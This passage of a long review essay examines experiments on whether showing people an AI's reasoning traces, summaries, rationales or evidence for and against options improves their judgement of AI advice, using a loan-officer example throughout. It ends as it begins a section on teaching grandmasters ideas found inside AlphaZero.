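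*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, May 2026) reports the most direct test. The researchers gave 559 people in the United States ten logic problems like those in the American law school admission test, with an AI chat window beside each one. In one problem, participants had to choose which of five statements most resembled Voltaire's remark that common sense is not so common.

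People had to put each problem to the AI at least once and could then ask it anything else. They chose an answer and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. After the last problem, they estimated how many of the ten they had solved. Each person had one of three displays:

- **Answer only:** the AI gave its answer without any reasoning.
- **Full trace:** the whole trace appeared first, and people had to press a button to see the answer.
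- **Summary:** a short summary of the reasoning appeared together with the answer.

The researchers chose problems on which the AI was right five times out of ten, so someone who always copied it would score 5.

| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| People's own estimate | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Average confidence in each answer | 80.7% | 81.1% | 83.3% |
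| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |
| Enjoyment and interest (−3 to +3) | 0.73 | 1.32 | 1.31 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 43.9 | 45.2 | 45.6 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 78.5 | 76.0 | 77.7 |

People with the full trace solved significantly fewer problems than either other group. Both groups that saw reasoning trusted the AI more and enjoyed using it more than the answer-only group. All three groups beat the AI's score of 5, but nobody worked without the AI, so the experiment can't show whether any display produced augmentation or synergy.

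Fernandes and colleagues had registered their predictions before collecting the data, and most of them failed.

| Outcome | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | Both reasoning displays beat answer only | Full trace did worst, and summary equalled answer only |
| Accuracy of self-assessment | Summary best, answer only worst | Full trace did worst, and summary was no better than answer only |
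| Trust and confidence | Both reasoning displays higher than answer only | True of trust but not of confidence |
| Workload | Full trace highest | No clear difference |
| Usability | Full trace lowest | No clear difference |

### Lower scores with the same confidence

The full-trace group overestimated its score by 2.44 problems on average, compared with 1.96 for the summary group and 1.74 for the answer-only group. All three groups thought they had solved about eight problems. The full-trace group had the largest gap because it solved fewer, not because it gave itself a higher estimate.

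In every group, people's estimates were almost unrelated to their scores, with correlations of 0.10 or less. Their confidence in individual answers was only slightly more informative, since it was 5 to 7 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Fernandes and colleagues also calculated the Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's confidence and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), where lower is better. The groups scored 0.289, 0.342 and 0.296, all worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying "50%" every time.

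The estimate of eight may have come from people's experience with chatbots in general. Nobody told them how often this AI was wrong or whether their own answers were right. The researchers promised a bonus of 40 pence for an accurate estimate but nothing for solving the problems, so people had less reason to check the reasoning than the participants who earned money for each maze.

People who said they plan, monitor and evaluate their own thinking when they work with AI overestimated their scores slightly more than others did, so a bank could not identify its careful officers by asking them how careful they are.

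### Processing fluency

People tend to mistake processing fluency, the ease with which they take in information, for understanding. After reading a clear explanation, they may feel they understand a problem even if they could not solve it or tell whether the explanation is right. A smoothly written trace could make the loan officer feel they had checked a decision when they had only read an explanation of it.

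Fernandes and colleagues think fluency helps explain their results. They support this with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a third factor. They tested whether trust and enjoyment link the displays to overestimation.

1. Compared with answer only, both reasoning displays raised enjoyment by 0.45 standard deviations.
2. Among people with the same display and the same level of trust, one standard deviation more enjoyment went with 0.15 standard deviations more overestimation.
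3. Multiplying the two gives 0.067 standard deviations, or about 0.14 of a problem.

The full-trace group's overestimate was 0.70 problems larger than the answer-only group's, so enjoyment would account for about a fifth of the difference. Trust had no clear effect of its own once the analysis included enjoyment, but the two are hard to separate because people who enjoyed the AI also tended to trust it.

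This is weak evidence for fluency. The enjoyment questions measured how interesting, exciting and new people found the experience, not how easy the text was to read. The questionnaire also had a scale for clarity and ease of use, on which the full trace scored highest, but the analysis left that scale out. People rated their enjoyment after the task, so those who believed they had done well may have enjoyed it more for that reason. And because the overestimate is people's estimated score minus their actual score, anything associated with low scores will also be associated with overestimation. For example, people who simply copied the AI's answers may have enjoyed the task and solved fewer problems.

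The main problem with the fluency explanation is that fluency should make people think they did better, but people's estimates of their own performance barely differed between groups. Raw traces aren't always fluent, either. Bhambri and colleagues found that people had much more trouble following DeepSeek-R1's traces than summaries. About 10% of the full-trace group described the text as a burden, and one of them asked the AI to "dumb it down." Fluency may explain why people liked seeing the reasoning, but the similar estimates give little reason to think it made them overrate themselves.

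In a preliminary paper, also called *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Kosch and colleagues (2026) had suggested two other causes, mental load and anchoring. A long trace might use up the attention people need to judge it, though the later workload ratings give this little support. The trace's argument might also pull readers towards its conclusion before they have formed their own view, even if the answer stays behind a button. The preliminary paper also reported an overestimate of 3.16 problems in the full-trace group, which fell to 2.44 after the team excluded ten more people, some of whom had given impossible estimates.

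### A different model and an extra button

The trace may not have caused the lower scores, because the full-trace group also differed from the others in two more ways. The other two groups used GPT-5, which shows only summaries of its reasoning, so the researchers gave the full-trace group gpt-oss-20b. This is a smaller OpenAI model that anyone can download, and it shows its whole trace.

Fernandes and colleagues matched the models by choosing problems on which both scored 5. This makes the initial answers comparable, but people could also ask follow-up questions, and GPT-5 may have handled those better. The researchers acknowledge that the models may also have differed in style and in the kinds of mistakes they made.

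The other difference, the button, gave people a chance to work out their own answer before seeing the AI's. Fernandes and colleagues argue that this should have helped, so the trace may do more harm than they measured. But such forcing functions can also lead people to reject correct advice, and anyone who skipped the button would have had to find the AI's answer in a long trace or do without it.

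The total scores don't show which kind of mistake increased. Suppose people shown only the answer solve 4.6 of the five problems the AI gets right and 1.6 of the five it gets wrong, for a total of 6.2. If a trace persuades them to follow the AI more, they might solve 4.8 and 0.7. If it confuses them or makes the answer harder to find, they might solve 3.9 and 1.6. Both total 5.5, but the first is overreliance and the second is underreliance, which need opposite remedies. Fernandes and colleagues don't report separate scores for right and wrong advice.

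A better experiment would use one model and compare its full traces with summaries of those traces. Another could separately vary whether people have to press a button. Until someone runs these experiments, the result shows only that this combination of model, trace and button led to lower scores.

The comparison between summary and answer only is much cleaner, because both groups used GPT-5 and neither had a button. The summary raised trust and enjoyment but not the number of problems solved. The 95% interval for its effect, calculated from the published averages and spreads, runs from about 0.4 problems fewer to 0.2 more, so any benefit was small. The summary group took 59 minutes on average, compared with 43 for the answer-only group, but spent part of that time on extra questions about the reasoning.

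This result seems to conflict with the large gain that Cohen and colleagues found from written rationales on the same type of problem. Their groups were small, so chance could explain some of the difference between the results. A rationale written to justify an answer may also be easier to check than a summary of how the model searched for one. The larger experiment is better evidence about the effect of reasoning summaries.

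### When the person knows something the AI doesn't

Loan officers sometimes know things that aren't in the file. An applicant might mention in an interview that she starts a better-paid job next month. The model can't take this into account, so the officer has a good reason to overrule it.

*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested whether people use such private information less when they see the AI's reasoning. In the study, 752 people played hiring managers. Each candidate had scores from 1 to 5 for education and experience, and participants learned from ten past decisions what the employer looked for. In each round they decided alone, saw the AI's recommendation, and then made a final decision. They earned 7.5 cents for each right decision but never learned which ones were right.

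After 20 rounds, participants also began to see a score for personality fit, which stood for what a manager learns by meeting a candidate. The researchers told them that the AI did not have this score. Of the three scores, fit had the largest effect in the formula that determined the right answers. One more point for fit multiplied the odds of hiring by about 4.5, compared with 3.3 for experience and 2.7 for education. The researchers designed the task so that the AI would be more accurate than people without the fit score and less accurate than people with it.

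One group saw only a message that the AI was thinking, followed by its recommendation. A second group also saw one paragraph of reasoning, and a third saw a longer text with three reasons.

| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, without the fit score | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, with the fit score | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy between the two halves | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

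People followed the AI less and became more accurate when they had information it lacked, whether or not they saw its reasoning. But those who saw reasoning reduced their reliance on the AI less, and their accuracy improved less. With the extensive reasoning, the improvement was 3.2 percentage points smaller, a reduction of about a sixth. That is less than one extra mistake over 20 decisions. "Crowds out" is a strong phrase for this effect, because people still used most of what they knew.

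Even the 3.2 points may overstate the harm. The gain is accuracy in the second half minus accuracy in the first, and Chen and colleagues report that reasoning made people modestly more accurate in the first half, when following the AI was a good idea. That higher starting point would shrink the gain even if reasoning did no damage later. The agreement rate in the second half is better evidence of harm. It was 4 points higher with either kind of reasoning, when the AI had less information than the person.

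Chen and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the texts weren't raw traces. For the extensive version, they told the model to give three reasons that "support the final decision," written as if the writer were still working it out. The result reads like a trace but is a rationale with the doubts and false starts removed. Chen and colleagues say that reasoning differs from ordinary explanations partly because it contains such signs of uncertainty, but their experiment can't show how people respond to them. It may still be a fair test of commercial products, which also show users a tidied version of the model's reasoning.

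### Flawed reasoning and stated certainty

*Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) varied the rationale itself. The 68 participants asked a simulated AI six factual questions, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast, and decided whether to accept its answers. Half of the rationales contained a planted error. Some rationales ended with a sentence expressing the AI's certainty or hesitation about its reasoning. The rationale appeared at once for some people, after a short delay for others, and only on request for the rest.

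| | Answers accepted | Trust in the answer (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rationale | 94% | 4.09 |
| Flawed rationale | 86% | 3.81 |
| States certainty | 96% | 4.14 |
| Says nothing about certainty | 91% | 3.97 |
| States doubt | 84% | 3.75 |
| Appears at once | 89% | 3.92 |
| Appears after a delay | 95% | 3.91 |
| Appears on request | 88% | 4.03 |

Timing made no significant difference, although groups of about 23 people are too small to rule out a moderate effect. The stated certainty affected acceptance at least as much as the content did. Changing one sentence to express certainty instead of doubt raised acceptance by 12 points, while removing a factual error raised it by 8. The researchers chose that wording arbitrarily, so it gave no indication of whether the answer was right.

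The drop from 94% to 86% may not reflect good judgement. In the published example, the AI's answer is right with or without the flaw in its rationale. The flawed rationale places Miami in California, then correctly concludes that it isn't on the West Coast. If the other questions worked the same way, everyone who rejected an answer because of its rationale made a mistake. Spitzer and colleagues found a gap of similar size when right advice about building styles came with wrong explanations. A flaw in the reasoning is a good reason to check the answer again, but it doesn't prove that the answer is wrong.

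Sun and colleagues write that flawed rationales reduced trust more than showing no rationale, but every condition in their experiment included a rationale. The experiment therefore shows how to make a rationale more or less convincing, but not whether people would have decided better without one.

Readers notice some flaws much more often than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one chain of thought about a moral question, such as whether the behaviour in a picture was acceptable, and asked whether the reasoning contained an error.

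| Chain of thought | People who reported an error |
|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% |
| Missing step or premise | 39.4% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |

People can spot a contradiction by comparing it with the rest of the text, but to notice a gap they have to think of what should be there. The loan officer has this problem when the model doesn't write down something that influenced it, such as a postcode. Park and colleagues also found that missing steps were the most common flaw in the reasoning that six models produced on their own.

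Confident wording, such as "definitely" and "it is evident that," reduced the share of people who reported an error from 47.0% to 40.5%. These averages seem to include the chains without errors, so some of the drop may reflect fewer false alarms. Confident wording did not raise trust, although it did in the fact-checking study. This may be because Sun and colleagues showed everyone both certain and hesitant rationales, which made the contrast obvious, while Park and colleagues showed each person only one text. People may also rely more on their own opinions when they judge a moral question.

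### Comparing the results

When people were shown an AI's reasoning, they reported more trust in it in the logic experiment and followed more of its recommendations in the hiring experiment. The amount of text mattered little. The full trace and the summary produced almost the same trust, and three reasons produced about the same agreement as one.

Showing the reasoning improved accuracy slightly when the AI knew as much as the hiring managers, probably reduced it somewhat when the managers knew more, and made no difference on the logic problems when it was shown as a summary. These results would make sense if reasoning works like a mild version of the persuasive explanation in the example with 100 decisions. The AI was right half the time on the logic problems, so the gains and losses could have cancelled out, but the logic experiment can't confirm this without separate figures for right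 and wrong advice.

The findings also seem to conflict on whether people pay attention to the traces they read. Fernandes and colleagues conclude that people treated the traces superficially, but Sun and colleagues' participants reacted to errors and said they had checked the steps. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this. Anyone who knows where Miami is can see that the rationale is wrong, while finding the flaw in an argument about a logic problem may take as much work as solving the problem. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026), people asked to look for planted errors found the faulty step in 95.5% of plain chains of thought, but these traces were only about four steps long.

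Readers of a longer trace might instead look for signs of care, such as the model correcting itself. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) finds that such visible deliberation does not reliably indicate how good the reasoning is, so an officer who trusted a recommendation because the model seemed to have thought hard about it could be misled.

Fernandes and colleagues recommend asking people for their own reasoning before showing them the AI's. In their experiment, 21% of the full-trace group and 29% of the summary group described forming their own answer and then comparing it with the AI's. But the hiring managers had to commit to a decision before seeing each recommendation, and those who saw reasoning still followed the AI more often, even when they knew it lacked the most important fact. Asking officers to decide first may help, but it probably won't be enough to keep them relying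 on what they know.

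## Attempts to build a more useful display of reasoning

Traces and rationales usually lead to one answer, so they give little help to a reader who wants to question it. Some researchers therefore add the case against the answer. Others keep the reasoning but change its layout to make it easier to check.

Tim Miller, who wrote the 2017 review of how people explain things, argued in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) that a system should often give people evidence for and against the options they are considering, rather than recommend one.

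### Evidence for and against each option

Miller imagines two friends, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always tells you what to do and then argues for it, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the reasons for and against it. When Miller asked an audience which they would rather have, over 100 people chose Prudence and three chose Bluster.

In Miller's main example, a doctor examines a skin lesion that could be any of seven conditions. The program narrows these down to three but doesn't pick one. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer, the program lists the evidence for that diagnosis (the lesion's colour, scarring, position on the back and occasional bleeding) and the evidence against it (the asymmetric shape, itching and a recent change of colour). The doctor can review the other two conditions in the same way.

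The proposal rests on research showing that experts tend to think of a likely answer quickly and then test it. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixed on their initial idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind did not do much better. Trainees who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions. A recommendation with a rationale supplies a conclusion but leaves out the evidence against it.

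Miller expects the approach to take more effort, so he intends it for important decisions that people make rarely enough to have time for them. He admits that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, also recommends the approach for experts in fields such as medicine and law.

### A test on house prices

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea with 302 people, who judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The model's favourite answer was right for six of the houses. To turn each feature of a house into evidence, the researchers used a measure called the weight of evidence. For an option h and a fact x, it is

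log [ P(x | h) / P(x | not h) ],

which is positive if the fact is more common when h is true and negative if it is less common.

In the loan case, suppose 40% of borrowers who default had missed a payment before, compared with 10% of those who repay. A missed payment then has a weight of ln 4, or +1.39, towards default. If 60% of defaulters and 90% of repayers have a steady job, the job has a weight of −0.41. The weights can be added if the two facts are independent within each group. If one borrower in ten defaults overall, an applicant with both a missed payment and a steady job has a 23% chance of defaulting.

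The first group saw the model's recommendation and the evidence about it. The second saw the same evidence without the recommendation. The third saw evidence for and against all three prices, also without a recommendation.

| Display | Agreed with the model when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Discrimination (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and its evidence | 82.2% | 73.9% | 8.3 |
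| Its evidence only | 58.8% | 54.2% | 4.5 |
| Evidence on all three prices | 75.6% | 53.3% | 22.3 |

People who saw evidence on every price made far fewer errors by following the model, but they also missed a few more right answers. Their confidence also matched their results slightly better. All three groups took about 18 minutes, so any extra effort did not take extra time.

The result depends on the model's accuracy. If everyone who rejected a wrong price then chose the right one, the plain recommendation would still give more right answers once the model was right on more than about 76% of houses. The true threshold is lower because, with three prices to choose from, some people who reject a wrong price will pick another wrong one.

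It's also unclear why the display worked. People who saw evidence on all three prices could tell when two of them were almost equally likely, and several participants wrote that they had noticed this. The other two groups couldn't see how close the alternatives were. A list of the model's probabilities for the three prices might have helped just as much, but Le and colleagues didn't test one.

The evidence also comes from the same model that would have made the recommendation. The correct price for one house was high, but all the evidence pointed to medium, with strong evidence against high, and all the participants chose medium.

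### The entrance-exam experiment

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tried a two-sided display with language models. It used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an argument about such a problem but mostly couldn't solve it. Each participant judged eight of DeepSeek-R1's answers as right or wrong. Four were right, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

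The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five displays. One group saw only the answer, one saw R1's full trace, and one saw a summary of the trace. The other two groups read a rationale that a different model had written afterwards. One of these groups read an argument that the answer was right, and the other read reasons for and against it.

R1 was right on half of the problems, so a person's accuracy is the average of the share of right answers they accept and the share of wrong answers they reject. Discrimination of advice is therefore twice that accuracy minus 100. The table applies this to the accuracy and acceptance rates that Palod and colleagues published.

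| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | Discrimination (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.9% | 53.3% | 53.8% | 8 |
| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 52.1% | 56.2% | 12 |
| One-sided rationale | 75.0% | 58.3% | 58.3% | 17 |
| Full trace | 76.0% | 55.2% | 60.4% | 21 |
| Two-sided rationale | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 21 |

These percentages imply that the analysis left out one or two people from each group. Another table in the paper, which leaves out fewer people, gives discrimination of 6, 15, 16, 21 and 21 points, in the same order.

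The paper's abstract describes traces and one-sided rationales as "persuasive but not informative" and says only the two-sided rationale really improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong. The table doesn't support this contrast, because the full trace did exactly as well as the two-sided rationale. Compared with the answer alone, the trace raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by only 2. A merely persuasive display would have raised both by similar amounts.

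The two displays lead to different mistakes. People who saw the trace accepted more answers, both correct and incorrect. People who saw the two-sided rationale accepted about as many answers as those who saw no explanation, but were better at choosing which to accept. Which display is better depends on how often the AI is right. If these acceptance rates stayed the same and the AI were right 80% of the time, people would judge about 70% of its answers correctly with the trace and 65% with the two-sided rationale. If the AI were usually wrong, the two-sided rationale would do better.

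The two displays don't differ significantly either (p = 0.93 for accuracy). People were more accurate with the two-sided rationale than with the answer alone in a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between problems (p = 0.032). But the simple difference in accuracy was 7.3 points, with a 95% interval that includes zero (−2.6 to 17.0). Palod and colleagues did not test the trace against the answer alone, but accuracy with the trace was so close to accuracy with the two-sided rationale that the result would probably have been similar. The evidence against the one-sided rationale is stronger. When the AI was wrong, people accepted its answer 58% of the time after reading a one-sided rationale, compared with 47% after reading a two-sided one (p = 0.017).

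This result does not necessarily conflict with the logic-problem experiment, in which the group with full traces did worst. People in that experiment had to solve the problems themselves, while everyone here only judged answers, all from the same model.

### When a bad trace is a useful warning

After each problem, participants also said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of one-sided rationales and 56.5% of full traces, even though the model that wrote the rationales had not produced the answers. This is an example of the known gap between how plausible an explanation seems and how faithfully it describes a model's reasoning.

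Working back from the published percentages gives the acceptance rates for explanations that people did and didn't find helpful.

| Display | Rated as | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | Helpful | 89% | 84% |
| Full trace | Unhelpful | 53% | 22% |
| Two-sided rationale | Helpful | 73% | 45% |
| Two-sided rationale | Unhelpful | 52% | 50% |

People who found a trace helpful accepted almost all of the model's answers. Nearly all of the trace's benefit came from cases in which people found it unhelpful. A confused trace may have warned them that the model was struggling, which a tidy rationale would have hidden. The two-sided rationale, by contrast, helped only the people who could make use of it. These results are only suggestive, because the groups were small and people gave their ratings after judging the answer. Some may have called a trace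 unhelpful because they had already rejected its conclusion.

The case against an answer can also be rather uninformative. For one calculus problem that R1 had solved correctly, it listed mistakes someone could make, such as forgetting to halve a result, with no sign that R1 had made any of them. A loan officer would learn nothing from reading that an applicant's income "might have been miscalculated", but could easily check the claim that "the rent in the file is €1,050, not €900". The display also gave reasons for and against only one answer, so the study tested a narrower idea than Miller's.

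Two-sided rationales seemed to help most when people had some idea how to solve the problem. Those who thought they could solve it with more time judged 64% of answers correctly with the two-sided rationale and 47% with the answer alone. Among people who said they already knew the solution, accuracy was 62% with the two-sided rationale and 80% with the answer alone. They could compare R1's answer with their own, and reading arguments on both sides may have led some of them to change their minds. There were few such cases, however.

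### Six formats for the same answer

Developers can also ask a model to organise its reasoning, for example by writing a plan first. Lim and colleagues compared six such formats in a study of 50 people. GPT-5 had solved the arithmetic, logic and factual problems correctly in all six formats. The researchers then planted one error in each of 42 reasoning traces and asked participants to find the faulty step. They also included correct traces to count false alarms.

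| Format | What people saw | Preferred overall | False alarms | Faulty step found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | Little or no working | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain chain of thought | One step after another | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Majority vote | One of five chains, with the level of agreement among them | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan first | A plan, then the steps that carry it out | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
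| Sub-questions | Smaller questions, answered in order | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| Template | A general method, then its application | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

The plan was the most popular format but among the worst for finding errors. People most often said that sub-questions made errors easiest to locate. Sub-questions did help them find the faulty step, but also caused the most false alarms. The plain chain of thought did best on both measures, and people also rated it the easiest to understand.

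Structure did make changes of approach easier to see. People noticed one in 64% of traces with a template and 60% of those with a plan, compared with 48% of direct answers. But they hardly agreed on which step mattered most. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, no format scored above 0.37, and the template scored 0.11.

The false-alarm rates are less reliable than the rates for finding errors. Each person judged one trace per format, either with or without an error, which leaves roughly 25 correct traces per format. The gap between 7.7% and 20.8% is about three false alarms. The gap between 95.5% and 57.1% in finding the faulty step is harder to attribute to chance. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because for the factual problems the researchers planted errors only in the sub-question and template formats, so those two had a different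 mix of errors from the plain chain of thought.

Lim and colleagues also acknowledge that each format came from its own prompt, so the traces differed in length, wording and detail as well as layout. A plan gives the reader more text to check, and it can look sensible even if a later calculation is wrong.

### Interactive layouts for the same steps

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is a better test of layout because it kept the reasoning steps the same across layouts. Each of 125 people reviewed ten solutions to school mathematics problems in one of four layouts, said whether each solution was right, and pointed out the faulty step if it wasn't.

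The baseline was ordinary text. The three interactive versions showed the problem and a summary of its numbers on the left and the solution on the right, with each quantity in its own colour on both sides. One version showed the solution's sentences one at a time. Another turned them into lines of simple code that the reader could step through. The third showed the solution as a graph, with lines connecting each number to the results computed from it.

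| Layout | Errors detected | Time per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 60 seconds |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 60 seconds |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 57.9 seconds |

With the graph, people missed 14.4% of errors instead of 26.5%, and they were slightly faster. One of the problems shows why. A bathroom floor is 10 tiles wide and 20 tiles long, with 6-inch tiles, and the task is to find its area in square feet. The graph would connect "10 tiles" and "6 inches" to a width of 5 feet, "20 tiles" and "6 inches" to a length of 10 feet, and those two results to an area of 50 square feet. If the solution had used 8 inches for the length, the wrong number would appear at the start of a line, next to a summary with the correct one. In a paragraph, the reader would have to remember the correct figure or scroll back to find it.

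The interactive text already produced 7 of the 12 points of improvement, so the summary, the colours and the step-by-step display may matter more than the graph itself. A further study could add these features one at a time.

The main uncertainty is whether the layout would cause false alarms. Zhou and colleagues drew on a collection of 500 solutions, 450 of which contained errors. A real assistant is usually right on problems like these, and a layout that helps people find errors could also make them suspicious of correct solutions. In addition, every fact, formula and calculation in the study's solutions was already labeled. In a real product, another program would have to add those labels, and it could make mistakes.

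### Editing the reasoning

Some displays also let people correct the reasoning. *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes Hippo, a program that turns a chain of thought into a tree of topics. If someone asks where to travel during spring break, one branch might cover beaches and split into popular and quiet ones. The user can edit, delete or add branches before the model writes its answer. Pointing at a sentence in that answer highlights the parts of the tree it came from.

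An early version stopped for approval at every branch, and people soon lost patience. The final version shows a question only when the model needs information about the user, such as a budget, and the user can skip the question.

In a study with 16 people, participants reported more control over the reasoning, a better understanding of it and more awareness of its assumptions than with a simpler editable display. They also felt more confident about their final decisions. Because these results are self-reported and the decisions involved trade-offs with no right answer, the study can't show whether people decided better.

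The editable tree lets people give the model information it lacks, which a read-only trace doesn't. The managers in the hiring experiment knew things the AI didn't, but they could only accept or overrule it. With an editable tree, a loan officer could add that the applicant starts a better-paid job next month and let the model recalculate. The officer would still need to check that the recommendation responds to the edit, because models sometimes keep their answer after a step changes. In those cases, editing would give people a false sense of control.

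### Following the work of software agents

People now need the most help with the traces of agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by taking actions such as editing code or clicking through websites. An agent's trace mixes actions, results and commentary, and can be far longer than the solution to a mathematics problem.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes a display for overseeing agents that use a computer on someone's behalf. Twelve people found errors about two thirds of a standard deviation faster with it. But according to *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), which summarises research on how people read agents' traces, the display improved people's confidence more than their accuracy. A supervisor who works faster and feels more confident, but catches few extra errors, may approve more bad work.

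The same summary describes how people supervise agents in practice. Seventeen developers said in interviews that they made spot checks and relied on rules of thumb instead of reviewing everything. Four software engineers paid less attention as a task went on and overlooked details in the AI assistant's output. In a comparison of ways to supervise computer-using agents, the method had more effect on how many problematic actions people encountered than on how well they corrected them.

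*From Watching to Steering* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Twenty people with experience of coding agents answered questions about ten traces from real programming sessions, shown either as a diagram or as the agent's ordinary log. They were better and faster at locating errors and working out their causes with the diagram. However, an ordinary log is a weak baseline, and the participants were given specific questions, whereas someone supervising an agent at work has to notice for themselves that something needs investigating.

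### What the helpful displays share

The more successful designs give readers something to compare the answer with. Zhou and colleagues put each number beside the problem it came from, and Le and colleagues put the evidence for one price beside the evidence for the others. The factory workers with heat maps also had a photograph of a faultless circuit board for comparison. Plans and templates gave people more to read but nothing independent to compare the answer with, and the two-sided rationale often gave them only general doubts.

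The successful designs also kept checking quick. People took no longer with the evidence on house prices or the interactive layouts than with the displays these replaced. But the people who looked for errors in these experiments knew that was their job, and some of them earned money for it. An officer who has seen 50 good recommendations in a row has much less reason to look for errors.

For the loan officer, such a display might show each figure in the model's reasoning beside the line of the file it came from, along with the same calculation for a loan of €5,000. The officer could quickly see that the model had used last year's rent, or that a smaller loan would be affordable. The display would not show that a postcode had influenced the model if the trace didn't mention it.

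## Explanations used to teach people

A display that reveals an outdated rent figure helps the loan officer with one application. An explanation could also teach the officer something that helps with later applications, even without the AI. Few experiments test for this. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 74 studies. The typical study lasted a single session and never told participants the right answers. Ten gave this outcome feedback in at least one condition, but only three of those tracked how people's use of the AI changed over time.

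The main aim of two experiments was to teach people. In one, grandmasters learned from a chess program, and in the other, members of the public learned to choose exercises for people with different needs.

### Finding an idea inside a chess program

Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess without human knowledge and plays better than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero for ideas that human players don't use, then tried to teach these ideas to four grandmasters who hold or have held world championship titles.

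AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. For each position, every layer of the network produces a list of numbers called activations. One of the two layers that Schut and colleagues examined produces 16,384 of them. The researchers assumed that an idea corresponds to a list of weights, one for each activation, called a direction. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the idea is present.

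They found these directions in four steps.

1. They collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. Such positions probably involve something the program learned late in its training.
2. For each position, they took the continuation that AlphaZero's search favoured and one or more that it rated as worse.
3. They looked for weights that gave the favoured continuation at least as high a score as the worse ones at every move.
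4. From all the weights that did this, they chose the set with the smallest total size. This makes most weights zero and so leaves out irrelevant activations.

In symbols, the program minimises

‖v‖₁ subject to v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every move t,

where v is the list of weights, ‖v‖₁ is the sum of their sizes, and zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ are the activations after move t in the favoured and the worse continuation. Weights that are all zero would satisfy this trivially, so they don't count. If the idea is something to avoid, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

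Suppose a layer had only three activations, with values of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5 in the favoured continuation and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 in the worse one. The weights (1, 0, 0) pass because they give the favoured continuation the higher score, 0.9 against 0.1. The weights (0, 0, 1) fail because they give it the lower score, 0.5 against 0.6. Each further comparison rules out more sets of weights.

Schut and colleagues then searched for other positions in which the same weights favoured AlphaZero's choice. These became puzzles that illustrate the idea.

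### Keeping the ideas that are new and teachable

Many of the directions described familiar ideas or applied to only one position. To find the teachable ones, Schut and colleagues used an AI student. For each idea, the student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the idea's puzzles. This requirement alone eliminated 97.6% of the ideas. They trained the student on some of the puzzles and tested it on others. The student improved much more than one trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, so the puzzles taught something beyond general chess skill.

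The researchers checked whether an idea was new by trying to reconstruct its direction from the main patterns of activation in AlphaZero's games and from those in grandmasters' games. They kept the idea only if the reconstruction from AlphaZero's games was closer for every number of patterns they tried. This removed 27.1% of the ideas that had passed the first filter, so 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both.

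The novelty filter tests novelty only indirectly. The directions came from AlphaZero's games, so they might match those games better even if the ideas were familiar. The grandmasters described moves as "something new" and "not natural," which gives some independent evidence that the ideas were new.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved White's bishop straight to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero plays it to g5 first, and it retreats to e3 after Black pushes a pawn to h6 to drive it away. The bishop ends up on the same square, but the pawn move has weakened the defences of Black's king. White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade, and still have the better position. With the pawn still on h7, White would be losing after that trade.

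### What the four grandmasters learned

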